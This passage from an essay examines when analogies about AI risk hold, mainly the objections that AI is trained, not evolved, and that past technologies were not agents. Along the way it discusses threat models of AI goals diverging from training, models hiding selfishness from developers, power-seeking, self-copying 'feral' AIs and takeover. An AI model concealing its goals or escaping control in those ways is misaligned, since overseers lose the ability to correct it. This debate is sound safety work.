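where F(x) might be the make, model, condition and so on of a car x, and G(x) its value. Someone can know such a rule without knowing the value of any car. Davies and Russell insist on this, because otherwise the precedent would be redundant. If we already had a formula for the price of a 1982 Mustang, we could apply it to Bob's car and would have no need to ask about John's.

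They describe a computer program that uses these rules. The program is asked for Jack's native language and has facts about two other people. Giuseppe is a man and six feet tall, like Jack, but he is Italian. Jill is a woman and two inches shorter, but she is British, like Jack. The program has the rule that nationality determines native language, so it ignores Giuseppe, although he has more in common with Jack, and infers from Jill that Jack's native language is English.

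The rule also shows which differences matter. If nationality (P) determines native language (Q), a difference outside P cannot matter to Q, so the objection that Jill is a woman is irrelevant. Giuseppe differs from Jack in nationality, so we can't infer Jack's language from his. But this doesn't show that their languages differ, because people of different nationalities often speak the same one.

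Under this rule, to support the objection "AI is trained, not evolved", B has to show that whether a mind's goals match what shaped it depends partly on whether training or evolution shaped it. A has to defend a list of the factors that determine this match that leaves this one out. They can discuss these lists without agreeing about AI's goals, just as we can know that nationality determines language without being able to predict a language's vocabulary or grammar from facts about the nation.

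Finding a correct rule is much harder. Davies and Russell say their method gives correct inferences if the determination rules are correct, but they leave open how to acquire those rules. They suggest deducing a rule from other known facts, working it out from many instances, or generalising from more specific rules. People arguing about very capable AI have no instances of it, so in practice they will compare lists of factors they find plausible.

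Real rules also have exceptions. For example, the program's rule about language does not cover the Swiss. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, an article in the philosophy journal *Dialogue*, objects that determination rules make reasoning by analogy purely deductive, which poorly describes how most people use precedents. In *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), Davies defined a statistical counterpart called uniformity, and both logical and probabilistic forms of relevance. The probabilistic form is more realistic for debates about AI, because a difference in something that usually affects the outcome weakens a precedent without making it worthless.

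### Four ways to narrow an objection

An objector can narrow an objection so that it rules out fewer precedents. They can explain how the difference matters, limit the objection to one question, claim only that the precedent should carry less weight, or combine several differences.

Naming the mechanism means saying how the difference would change the outcome. A does this by objecting that today's models can't yet get away with disobedience. The relevance premise is now that good behaviour under effective supervision is no evidence about a system's goals. A can now make the objection and still cite human evolution, because people are able to defy what evolution selected them for, and many do when they use contraception. B can also investigate the objection, for example by studying what models do when they have a real chance to misbehave. An objector who finds the mechanism may no longer need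 to argue about precedents. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* notes that working out which properties matter may produce a direct argument for the conclusion, after which the comparison serves mainly as an illustration.

An objector who limits the objection to one question can still use the precedent for others. Vivek S, for example, relies on past technologies to predict how AI will spread through the economy and rejects them only as evidence about whether AI will automate all mental work. If he had said only that AI is different from electricity, his objection would also have ruled out using electricity to predict how AI will spread.

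An objector can claim that a difference makes a precedent less informative without claiming that it makes the precedent useless. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B would put the probability that an AI's goals won't match its training objective at 0.3 without the evolutionary precedent, and at 0.6 if the precedent were certainly informative. With a 0.5 chance that it is informative, B's estimate should be 0.45. If a check lowers that chance to 0.2, as in the earlier example, the estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. Showing that the precedent is uninformative would lower it to 0.3. An objector who claims only the drop from 0.45 to 0.36 has much less to prove, and other precedents with the same difference lose only some of their weight.

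Combining differences works when they matter only together. The believer's reply about slavery mentions both power and goals. Civilian governments control armies that could overthrow them, and farmers control cattle, whose goals aren't human, so perhaps control becomes hopeless only when great power and alien goals come together. The result depends on how the objector joins the differences. If a precedent is uninformative when the controlled party had little power *and* broadly human goals, the premise rules out slavery but not armies or cattle. If a precedent is uninformative when the controlled party had little power *or* broadly human goals, the premise rules out all three, and nearly every other precedent too. People who list many differences often intend the "and" version but argue as if any one difference were enough.

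### Checking a narrowed objection

An objector who knows which precedents the premise must not cover can add conditions until it excludes them. Lincoln's imaginary opponent on slavery did something similar whenever he changed his reason. A commenter on the list of fully general counterarguments describes the same move in a dispute about creation. Someone says that the world was created and is told that living things evolved. They then say that the world was created *through* evolution, and count all the evidence for evolution as evidence for their view. The commenter answers that the new position was less probable to begin with than the old one, because it requires two things to be true instead of one.

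This calculation doesn't apply to a narrowed premise, which is more likely to be true than the one it replaces because it covers fewer cases. In the same way, it is safer to say that all the swans on one lake are white than that all swans are. But the premise may become so narrow that it covers only the precedent the objector wanted to dismiss. It then repeats the conclusion that we can learn nothing from this precedent, without giving any reason to believe it.

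Objectors can guard against this by writing down the narrowed premise before checking which precedents it spares, then applying it to cases that nobody in the debate disputes, preferably ones unrelated to AI. A's premise was that good behaviour under effective supervision tells us nothing about goals. This is plausible for drivers who slow down for a speed camera, since we learn very little from this about whether they care about the speed limit. It is much less plausible for new employees. Employers watch them closely for a trial period and treat honest work as some evidence of how they will behave later, and would hardly bother if they learned nothing from it. So A should say "tells us less" instead of "tells us nothing".

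Changing a premise for a reason like this is legitimate. Another commenter, replying to the example about creation, said that one should point out when someone has changed position, but that doing so honestly brings the two sides closer together. Once A has weakened the claim to "tells us less", B's precedent counts for something, and A should say so.

### Can a difference count against a comparison in general?

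In 2024 David Manheim and Steven Byrnes, who both work on risks from AI, disagreed about whether a comparison can be bad in general or only for a particular purpose. People often compare the danger from AI with biorisk, the danger of catastrophe from natural diseases, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, Manheim had argued that the differences were "much more compelling" than the similarities.

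Manheim compared biological and AI risks in three respects. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and have had a very long time to adapt, but AI could also attack computer systems, governments and economies that were not built to withstand it. The world had spent decades learning to contain diseases and had banned biological weapons, while measures against AI risks were almost entirely theoretical. Biology also had mandatory reporting and clear safety standards, which AI lacked. Manheim added that these differences were a reason for caution but did not rule out using similar strategies for both.

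Some readers disputed Manheim's account of biology. One pointed out that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and another doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood. Byrnes objected to the method, writing that Manheim seemed to be adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get a "General Factor of Analogizability". He asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences. Byrnes said this question has no meaning without a topic, since the two men are extremely similar in a conversation about animal anatomy but probably quite different in one about films or exercise. Whether a difference invalidates a point made with a comparison depends on the point.

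Manheim's own list supports Byrnes here. The difference in what pathogens and AI can attack matters a great deal to a proposal to make society resistant to AI the way vaccines make bodies resistant to disease, but it has little bearing on whether careful laboratories have accidents. The lack of reporting rules for AI is not an argument against copying biology's rules, because it is the reason someone would want to copy them.

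Manheim replied that he was responding to how people actually used the comparison. In his experience, they either made it carefully and discussed the relevant differences, or made it badly and misled people. Using Byrnes's example, he imagined repeatedly hearing that anyone who dislikes Steve will dislike David, or that the two must agree on how to discuss AI because both worry about it. He would then feel entitled to say that Steve is generally an unhelpful analogue for David and that people should be more careful. He said that, unlike Byrnes's ideal reasoners, the people he was hearing from did not keep the different points apart.

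This is a reasonable defence of a general warning. If most uses of a comparison are bad, it makes sense for a listener who can't examine each one to start with little trust in it. Long lists of differences can also have some value when nobody knows which factors matter. Davies and Russell reject overall similarity as a justification for analogies, but allow that it can be a successful guide when there is no precise information about which features are relevant. But low initial trust doesn't answer someone who has said exactly which feature of biorisk they are relying on. Byrnes's rule applies to that person, and Manheim would have to show that AI differs in that feature.

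Manheim and Byrnes disagreed less than the title of the post suggested. Manheim offered to change it to say that biorisk is *often* unhelpful, or misleading as a *general* analogy, and Byrnes thought either would be an improvement. In reply to another comment, which said that nobody can explain anything without analogies, Manheim agreed that we need them. He did not object to saying that AI is progressing exponentially and that COVID-19 taught us to intervene early in such cases. He strongly opposed saying that AI needs regulation "the way biological pathogens are" regulated, because that doesn't specify which features the two are supposed to share.

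## The objection that AI is trained, not evolved

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a fuller version of A's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who went on to invent birth control and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody who knew only what selection rewarded could have predicted these inventions. They expect the link between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about to be just as complicated.

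They use evolution for only this part of their case. To reach the conclusion in the book's title, they add that developers will find some complications hard to spot and fix, since some may appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time or built other AIs. They concede that if every complication showed up early and had an easy solution, only a foolish developer's AI would kill everyone. The evolutionary precedent still concerns whether an AI's goals will match its training objective.

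### Two ways of shaping a mind

Natural selection works on a population whose members differ. Some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring tend to resemble their parents, so traits that help an organism reproduce become more common over many generations. Genetic differences arise through copying errors and the mixing of parents' DNA, without anyone working out which changes would help.

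Developers train language models by gradient descent, which works on a single model. The model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. The training program gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that helps and repeats this with new text. Later stages of training do something similar with rewards for good answers.

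Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training and evolution differ. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of their book's online supplement, describes both as blindly adjusting something internal to get a required external behaviour. But natural selection had to fit everything it learned about building a human into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and could add only a handful of bits in each generation. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter with each batch of text, and in practice it learns more from a thousand batches than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations. They even warn against loose biological comparisons, such as placing the language models of early 2023 at the level of insects or lizards, because the two processes are so different.

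So both sides accept B's sentence. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, Doomimir says that of course there are differences, but he doesn't think they are relevant to the morals he draws. He and B disagree only about the relevance premise.

Other critics dispute the account of evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, objects that evolution has no goals, and Simplicia suggests describing what selection rewarded more concretely. We say that a farmer breeds cows for milk, though we could say he breeds them for fitness, since the cows he picks are the ones that leave offspring. If we describe natural selection as we describe the farmer's breeding, it rewarded our ancestors for mating, hunting, gathering and making allies, and people still want to do most of these things. The proves-too-much test doesn't apply to this reply,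 because the reply doesn't cite a difference between AI and evolution.

### Testing the bare objection

B's relevance premise is that minds shaped by selection rather than training provide no evidence about whether a trained AI's goals will match its training objective. This excludes evidence from human evolution, as B intended, but also from dog breeding.

An objection that selected minds are uninformative about AI would also rule out breeding, which some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think is a better precedent than evolution. One critic, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues that breeders choose which behaviour to favour and in what surroundings, as AI developers do. Breeders wanted dogs to be good companions, not to spread their genes as widely as possible, and by that standard they did well. Over some ten thousand years with people, dogs have developed strong hormonal responses to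 human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. The critic admits that a superintelligent dog might still be dangerous, since it might replace us with owners who played with it more. The critic's position is consistent because it doesn't treat selected minds as uninformative.

Simplicia comes closer to relying on dogs while dismissing evolution. She complains that biological evolution "is just not the same thing as ML training" (ML is machine learning), but later says that even selective breeding basically works, since it has given us loyal dogs and meaty livestock. These claims may be consistent. She thinks training shapes behaviour much better than breeding does, because nobody could breed an animal that speaks perfect English, and if the cruder method succeeds, the better one should too. An objector can cite this difference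 and still rely on dogs, because it makes breeding's failures less worrying for AI and its successes more encouraging.

That defence works only if training is better at instilling goals as well as skills. Doomimir gives examples of breeding going wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small group size, the insects began to eat larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia answers that such results surprise only people who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. This is convincing about the hens, whose bullying is easy to explain afterwards, but it is much less clear whether developers could foresee the equivalent in a system more intelligent than they are.

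A commenter in another discussion of the book also thinks the breeding comparison leaves out a change of circumstances. An AI may go from an assistant with few options to being able to take over, and its developers can't test it in that position beforehand, because it wouldn't believe the test was real. Dogs have never faced a change like this, but humans gained many new options when they developed technology, which is a reason to prefer the evolutionary precedent on this point.

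B's premise, as worded above, does not rule out animal training or a child's learning as evidence. A sniffer dog learns from rewards, and a child learns from rewards, corrections and example. But both start with brains that evolved. If B means that nothing shaped by evolution can be informative, the premise rules out the dog and the child as well, leaving only AI systems as evidence. B's remark could mean either, so someone running the test should ask B whether a child's learning is evidence.

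Neither reading of the objection rules out today's language models as precedents, but someone who draws lessons only from them still has to give A a reason to think that the difference between training and evolution matters.

### Pope's narrower objection

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope gave such a reason in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept its goals in line stop working. People who expect it often cite the rapid growth of human abilities as a precedent.

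Pope argues that evolution shaped a learning process, not the finished mind. The genome sets up a brain's starting arrangement, and the brain then learns for itself. If a brain updates itself twice a second, which he considers conservative, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution takes one step. When the person dies, what they learned is lost, except for what they passed on through culture. Even if only 1 part in 10,000 of each generation's learning is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. He thinks this is why human abilities grew so quickly.

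AI developers, by contrast, put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training millions of small ones, deleting each afterward and slightly adjusting the design. Pope concludes they have no neglected resource of this size to exploit. He still thinks AI could advance very fast by other routes, such as AIs doing AI research, but says we should study those routes directly.

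Pope applies the same idea to goals. Some people describe humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one, where its behaviour changed. Pope answers that a modern person's brain has learned in the modern world since birth. A hunter-gatherer and an office worker are separate training runs with much the same initial design but different data, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a single trained system moves to a new environment.

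The relevance premise is now that a process that shapes only how minds learn is no evidence about whether a trained mind's goals will match its training objective. This rules out human evolution, and dog breeding as well, since breeders choose genes but do not direct the puppies' learning. It does not rule out animal training or a child's learning, because there the rewards act on the same mind whose goals we are asking about. Pope considers learning within a lifetime much more informative than evolution. His objection passes the test because it does not rule out the precedent he relies on, and the reason he gives would apply to any process that shapes only how minds learn.

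Whether the premise is true is a separate question. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from this, because they know why it happens and don't use landmines. Pope says this reasoning requires that we understand the mechanism in the precedent and know that it is absent from AI development. We know much less about how people came to want what they want than about why the cars explode, and the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes biologists as still exploring guesses about how traits such as friendship evolved.

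Researchers also disagree about how much of a mind evolution leaves to learning. Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), thinks it is basically correct that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He adds that another school, which includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Yudkowsky and Soares, he says, seem closer to that school. If the second school is right, evolution specified many of our desires more directly, and the difference Pope describes is smaller than he thinks.

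His point about training runs also answers only one form of the precedent. Hunter-gatherers didn't want to spread their genes either. They wanted food, sex and the safety of their children, and in their circumstances this led to more descendants. So A can drop the claim that human goals changed between the ancestral and modern worlds and still say that selection for one thing produced minds that wanted other things. Pope would have to answer this with his first point, that evolution acted on the design of the learner and not on the learner.

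Since 2023 developers have increasingly trained models to reason at length before they answer, often rewarding the final result. A LessWrong user asked whether this makes evolution a better comparison, since a long stretch of reasoning is a little like a lifetime that ends in a single score. Another user replied that developers can also reward or penalise steps in the reasoning, which evolution can't do with an organism's experiences, and that a model keeps what it has learned about human values instead of starting from nothing each time. These seem good reasons to think that Pope's difference survives the new methods. But the difference now depends partly on how developers choose to train, and a developer who rewarded only results would move closer to evolution.

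### The same scrutiny for the child

Pope also relies on the human comparison in "AI Is Easy to Control", an essay he wrote with Nora Belrose. One reader, replying to a post in which Matthew Barnett urged people to rely less on analogies, summarised the essay as saying that aligning an AI is much like aligning a human, but easier because developers have full access to the AI's parameters. The reader asked whether an AI would learn our concepts as a child does, whether humans are born with tendencies that make them easier to align, and whether it was irrelevant that an AI might be vastly more intelligent and powerful than us.

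As a bare objection, the point about intelligence and power fails in the same way as A's objection to language models, because it rules out evolution and nearly everything else. It works better as a narrowed objection. Parents can correct a child for years because the child depends on them, and later the law and the neighbours limit what the adult can do. Neither dependence nor outside limits would restrain an AI that no longer needed anyone's approval. Pope's objection to evolution doesn't answer this, because it is about another difference. The reader has shown that Pope and Belrose examined one precedent much more closely than the other, but not that their objection to evolution proves too much.

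Yudkowsky and Soares do consider the comparison with raising a child in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their supplement. They ask why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors learned to predict other people by using their own brains as a model of them, and that the feelings they imagined affected their own. This worked because other people had the same kind of brain. An AI has no toes and no human nervous system, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside. Upbringing and culture affect people as they do partly because of how human brains already work, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't just raise an AI like a child and expect it to become a good citizen.

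This objection relies on a mechanism, and it rules out human upbringing as evidence that an AI will become kind, but not, for instance, as evidence about whether rewards can instil habits. Yudkowsky and Soares can also still use evolution to argue that goals may not match the training objective, since that is a different question.

### Room in the genome

Another of their explanations of kindness causes them more difficulty. In the supplement they suggest that genes for genuine friendship were a simple way to make our ancestors look like good friends, since a small genome had no room for a complete guide to lying. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of patterns in a model, so the model can look friendly in every conversation without being friendly.

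But the small genome may also explain why people don't care about spreading their genes. The LessWrong critic who compared AI training to dog breeding makes this point, building on an earlier remark by Yudkowsky. Nothing in our genome represents the concept of genetic fitness, and people took thousands of years to think of it, so selection could hardly have made our ancestors want it. A language model can explain genetic fitness on request. If evolution failed to instil its objective because the genome lacked room, gradient descent doesn't have that problem, and the precedent becomes less informative about the question Yudkowsky and Soares use it to answer.

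They answer that understanding a goal isn't the same as having it. In their example, a model doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. The critic accepts the distinction but thinks developers can connect concepts to motives, since many models recognise when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently question it. This is evidence about how models behave, but it would be stronger if we knew they would do the same when they had something to gain by behaving differently. Still, the precedent of evolution can't settle this, because our ancestors never understood the objective they failed to adopt.

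Other critics list things that developers can do and evolution couldn't. A summary of Pope's earlier criticisms of Yudkowsky, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, includes the argument that evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they dislike. In his criticism of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill adds that developers can observe an AI in many carefully chosen situations, train it away from wanting power, and partly look inside it.

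These differences rule out different precedents. Breeders and parents can also respond to behaviour they dislike, so an objection based on that ability doesn't rule out dogs or children as precedents. No breeder or parent can inspect and adjust the individual connections in a brain. If a precedent is informative only when someone could do that, only AI systems qualify.

A defender of the book replied that the differences MacAskill lists concern the whole development process, while the comparison with evolution concerns what a single training run produces. Another reader doubted that the book makes this distinction. The defender has a point about some of the differences. Looking inside a model might help developers notice that its goals are wrong, but it doesn't explain why training would have given it the right ones. It is relevant to the book's other claims, that the complications will be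 hard to spot and hard to fix. We can judge those claims by how well the methods work on current models, without mentioning evolution.

### Is selection really so different?

Oliver Sourbut's post *Conditions for mathematical equivalence of Stochastic Gradient Descent and Natural Selection* challenges one defense of the bare objection, which is that evolution searches at random while gradient descent calculates which way to move. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, uses a random sample of the data at each step. Sourbut builds three simplified models of natural selection and argues that, when mutations are very small, each takes a noisy gradient step.

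A stripped-down case shows why. Let x be a genome, written as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be its fitness. A mutant differs from its parent by a small random change d, which is equally likely to point in any direction. If parent and mutant are equally fit, each has a probability of 1/2 of winning. If the mutant is fitter, its chance is a little higher, and for small changes it is about

1/2 + k(∇f · d)

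Here ∇f, the gradient, records how steeply fitness rises with each number in x, and k is a positive number that measures how strongly selection favours the fitter of the two. The genome changes by d if the mutant wins and stays the same if it loses, so the average change is

E[d × (1/2 + k(∇f · d))] = kσ²∇f

where σ² is the variance of the mutation in each direction. The 1/2 contributes nothing, because a change in one direction is as likely as the opposite change. What remains points along the gradient. If fitness rises twice as steeply with one number as with another, selection will on average move the first number twice as far, although nobody has calculated anything.

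A commenter disputed the word "equivalence". In stochastic gradient descent the noise comes from sampling the data, so two parameters can be forced to rise and fall together, while in Sourbut's first model they would vary independently. Step sizes also differ, and the result holds only for tiny steps, whereas much of gradient descent's practical success comes from using large ones. The commenter added that almost any hill-climbing method would count as equivalent by this standard.

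Sourbut accepted that he had not matched the noise and that his models are far from real biology, but thought these details unimportant for the conclusions people usually draw. The commenter replied that this depends on the conclusion, and the same is true here. The details matter a great deal for predicting which of two training methods will produce a better model, but much less for the general claim that selecting minds for achieving something need not produce minds that want it. Sourbut doubts that this claim ever needed mathematical support.

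So the result weakens the bare objection when it rests on selection being random. It doesn't weaken Pope's objection, which concerns what the process acts on, not how it searches. Sourbut himself observes that genomes are more like settings for a learning process than like complete minds. He thinks evolution provides a reasonable starting estimate for general claims about AI, but that specific evidence will easily override it.

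### Would an unevolved AI want to dominate?

The difference between training and evolution can support a conclusion as well as dismiss a precedent. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*'s blog network, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that AI never needed to evolve and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to the impulse to dominate others. According to Turing Post's summary in *AI Taking Over the World*, they also argued that intelligence provides the means to reach a goal but not the goal itself, and that among animals the pursuit of dominance is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

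The question now is whether an AI will try to dominate us. Zador and LeCun's argument makes better sense as a claim about causes, that evolved creatures want to dominate because selection rewarded it, and AI lacks that history. This uses evolution as evidence, so it passes the test. The argument would fail if they meant that evolved creatures tell us nothing about an AI's drives, because they would then have to give up their own evidence about animals and testosterone.

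The evidence about animals is weaker than it looks, though, because every animal in the comparison evolved. The comparison may show that cleverer animals aren't more domineering, but it can't show what goals a clever system with no evolutionary history will have.

If AI won't want to dominate because it never evolved, then it won't be kind for the same reason, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares say. An optimist who accepts the first conclusion and rejects the second needs to explain how an AI would become kind without also wanting to dominate. A possible explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and not domineering, but that depends on what developers train for, so the absence of evolution no longer matters much. It isn't enough to say that a model picks up kindness from human writing, because human writing contains plenty of ambition too.

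Pessimists can accept both conclusions, because they have another reason to expect an AI to seek power. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so an AI might pursue them even without an instinct to dominate. Boudry and Friederich mention this reply to Zador and LeCun in *The Selfish Machine?* but treat it as outside the paper's scope.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss a different reply, from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems do undergo natural selection. They vary, some do better than others in the market, and developers copy the successful ones, which meets the conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, as it has in nature. If he is right, "trained, not evolved" is a false contrast, because a system can be both.

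Boudry and Friederich agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. They call AI systems domesticated as long as people control which ones get copied, but warn that this doesn't make the systems safe, since some breeders have wanted vicious dogs and an army might want lethal AIs.

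The difference Boudry and Friederich point to is therefore that people select AIs deliberately, whereas nature selected our ancestors blindly. This gives them a reason to reject wild animals' selfishness as a precedent without also rejecting dogs and livestock, the precedents they rely on, so their objection passes the test. It also holds only while the facts stay as they are. If AIs began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for resources, Boudry and Friederich think they could become gravely dangerous and as selfish as Hendrycks fears. They call this "going feral".

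Boudry and Friederich are less persuasive on deception. Hendrycks and others have suggested that an AI that understood what its developers were selecting for might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection for meekness will *create* selfishness, but an AI might acquire selfish goals in some other way and then hide them. They accept that their argument doesn't rule this out. Dogs are little help as a precedent here, because they don't work out which traits breeders want and then fake them.

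Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a reply to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI able to evolve could become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry agrees with them that evolutionary thinking can contribute to the debate about AI, and that the debate pays too much attention to the human level as a threshold. The objection "AI is trained, not evolved" describes how people develop AI now, and anyone who makes it should be ready to withdraw it if that changes.

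### Which versions pass

| Version of the objection | Question at issue | Precedents it rules out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI is trained, not evolved", with no reason given | Will an AI's goals match its training objective? | Human evolution and dog breeding; on a wider reading, children and trained animals too | Fails for anyone who relies on one of these; otherwise consistent, but unsupported |
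| Selection searches at random and gradient descent doesn't | The same | Human evolution and dog breeding | Fails for anyone who relies on breeding; Sourbut's result also weakens the reason |
| Pope: evolution shaped the learning process, not the individual mind | The same | Human evolution and dog breeding | Passes, since Pope relies on learning within a lifetime; depends on how much of the mind is learned |
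| Developers can correct behaviour they dislike, and evolution couldn't | The same | Human evolution | Passes for people who rely on dogs or children |
| Developers can inspect and adjust every part of the mind | The same | Everything except AI systems | Fails for anyone who also relies on dogs or children |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: human kindness came from particular features of our evolution | Will an AI be kind? | Human upbringing | Passes, but their point about the small genome weakens their own use of evolution on the question of goals |
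| Evolved creatures tell us nothing about an AI's drives | Will an AI try to dominate us? | All animals and humans | Fails for Zador and LeCun, who rely on animals |
| Selection caused the drive to dominate, and AI has no such history | The same | None, since it uses evolution as evidence | Passes, but leaves other reasons to seek power |
| Boudry and Friederich: people select AIs deliberately | Will selection make AIs selfish? | Wild animals, and humans as evolution shaped them | Passes while people control which systems get copied |

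## The objection that past technologies were not agents

People who expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control mostly argue from earlier technologies, not from evolution. For example, electricity took decades to change factories, and it never escaped anyone's control. A common answer is that electricity was a tool, whereas AI is an *agent*, a system that pursues goals and chooses its own steps towards them. If someone asks an AI agent to book a holiday, it may search for flights, compare prices and pay for a hotel without anyone choosing each step.

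The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He called this the most important thing to understand about AI. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but Harari compared AI to a knife that makes that decision itself.

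### AI as a normal technology

The best-known statement of the view this objection opposes is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed the economy. They conclude that AI will take decades to have effects on that scale, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

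They argue that a better AI method changes the economy little until someone turns it into a product, people learn to use it and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Their main precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that it barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing workers differently.

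Narayanan and Kapoor also think mistakes slow progress. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but it took over two decades because nobody could let them learn by crashing. As for adoption, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures predate most of today's agents, so the argument depends more on the obstacles than on the figures.

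They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they don't think keeping control is particularly hard. In September 2025 they added in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Harari's remark challenges their view of control more directly than what they say about factories.

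### Testing the bare objection

Suppose someone offers "AI is an agent, and past technologies weren't" as a complete answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. The relevance premise is then that we can learn nothing about how AI will spread, or how people can govern it, from a technology that was not an agent. This rules out electricity and the internet, as the objector intends, but it also rules out nuclear weapons, airliners and medicines, which supply many of the precedents for regulating AI. Hatz reviews proposals that borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), from the American regulators of nuclear power and aviation, and from the regulation of drugs. Someone who wants governments to license AI models as they license drugs can't also accept the relevance premise.

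An objector can easily apply this difference only to the precedents they disagree with. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote a sceptic who says that nobody rushed to write rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly them. An objector might reply that aeroplanes weren't agents, then recommend that AI companies copy the accident investigations that helped make flying safe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy avoid this inconsistency because their reply doesn't mention agency. They say that AI is already acting in the world, so safety work can't wait until people have finished inventing it.

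A person can consistently call AI an agent and cite a nuclear precedent for governing it. In 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders proposed an oversight body like the IAEA, and OpenAI has since built AI agents. They would contradict themselves only if they had also dismissed someone else's precedent for governing AI because it involved no agent.

Dan Hendrycks sees AI as a competitor with interests of its own and expects competition to favour selfish systems, but he still borrows from the history of nuclear weapons, which have no interests. In a 2025 strategy paper, he and his colleagues adapt Mutual Assured Destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", if rival states could all sabotage one another's AI projects, they might all avoid risking a bid for dominance.

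These positions don't conflict, because the nuclear precedent is used to predict what governments will do, and governments pursued goals during the Cold War as they do now. The AI's agency could still matter in one way. A warhead can't move itself, but an AI that could copy itself to other computers might survive an attack on its data centre, which would make the threat of sabotage weaker than Hendrycks's argument requires.

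Harari himself uses precedents that weren't agents. He asked his audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which can own property and go to court. New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons, and India has recognised certain gods. Harari called this "just legal fiction", because humans make the decisions on the river's behalf, and said that AIs "can actually make decisions by themselves". The rivers show that a country can grant legal rights to something without a mind, but not what happens when the holder can use those rights without human help. Harari cites the difference only on the question of who makes the decisions. If he had said that only agents are informative about legal personhood, he would have ruled out his own examples.

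### Precedents that were agents

The agency objection still allows people, animals and states as precedents. It also allows corporations if we treat their executives' decisions as the corporations' own. Harari doesn't, and he groups corporations with rivers and gods.

Harari's favourite precedents are people. He compares AIs to immigrants who may be loyal to a foreign company or government, and he tells the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries helped him, decided they liked the country and took it over. The question is whether we'll keep control of systems we bring in to solve a problem. Mercenaries pursue goals and choose their own steps, so Harari can cite them as a precedent and still object that knives are not agents.

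That makes him consistent, but it doesn't make Vortigern a good precedent. Historians doubt much of the story, which comes from later writers. Even if it happened as Harari tells it, rulers hired foreign soldiers for centuries, and many of those soldiers took their pay and went home. The popes have employed Swiss guards for five hundred years, and the guards have never seized the Vatican. Harari needs a reason to think AIs will be more like the Saxons than the Swiss, for example that they'll be stronger than their employers or want something their employers have.

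### Machines that chose their own steps

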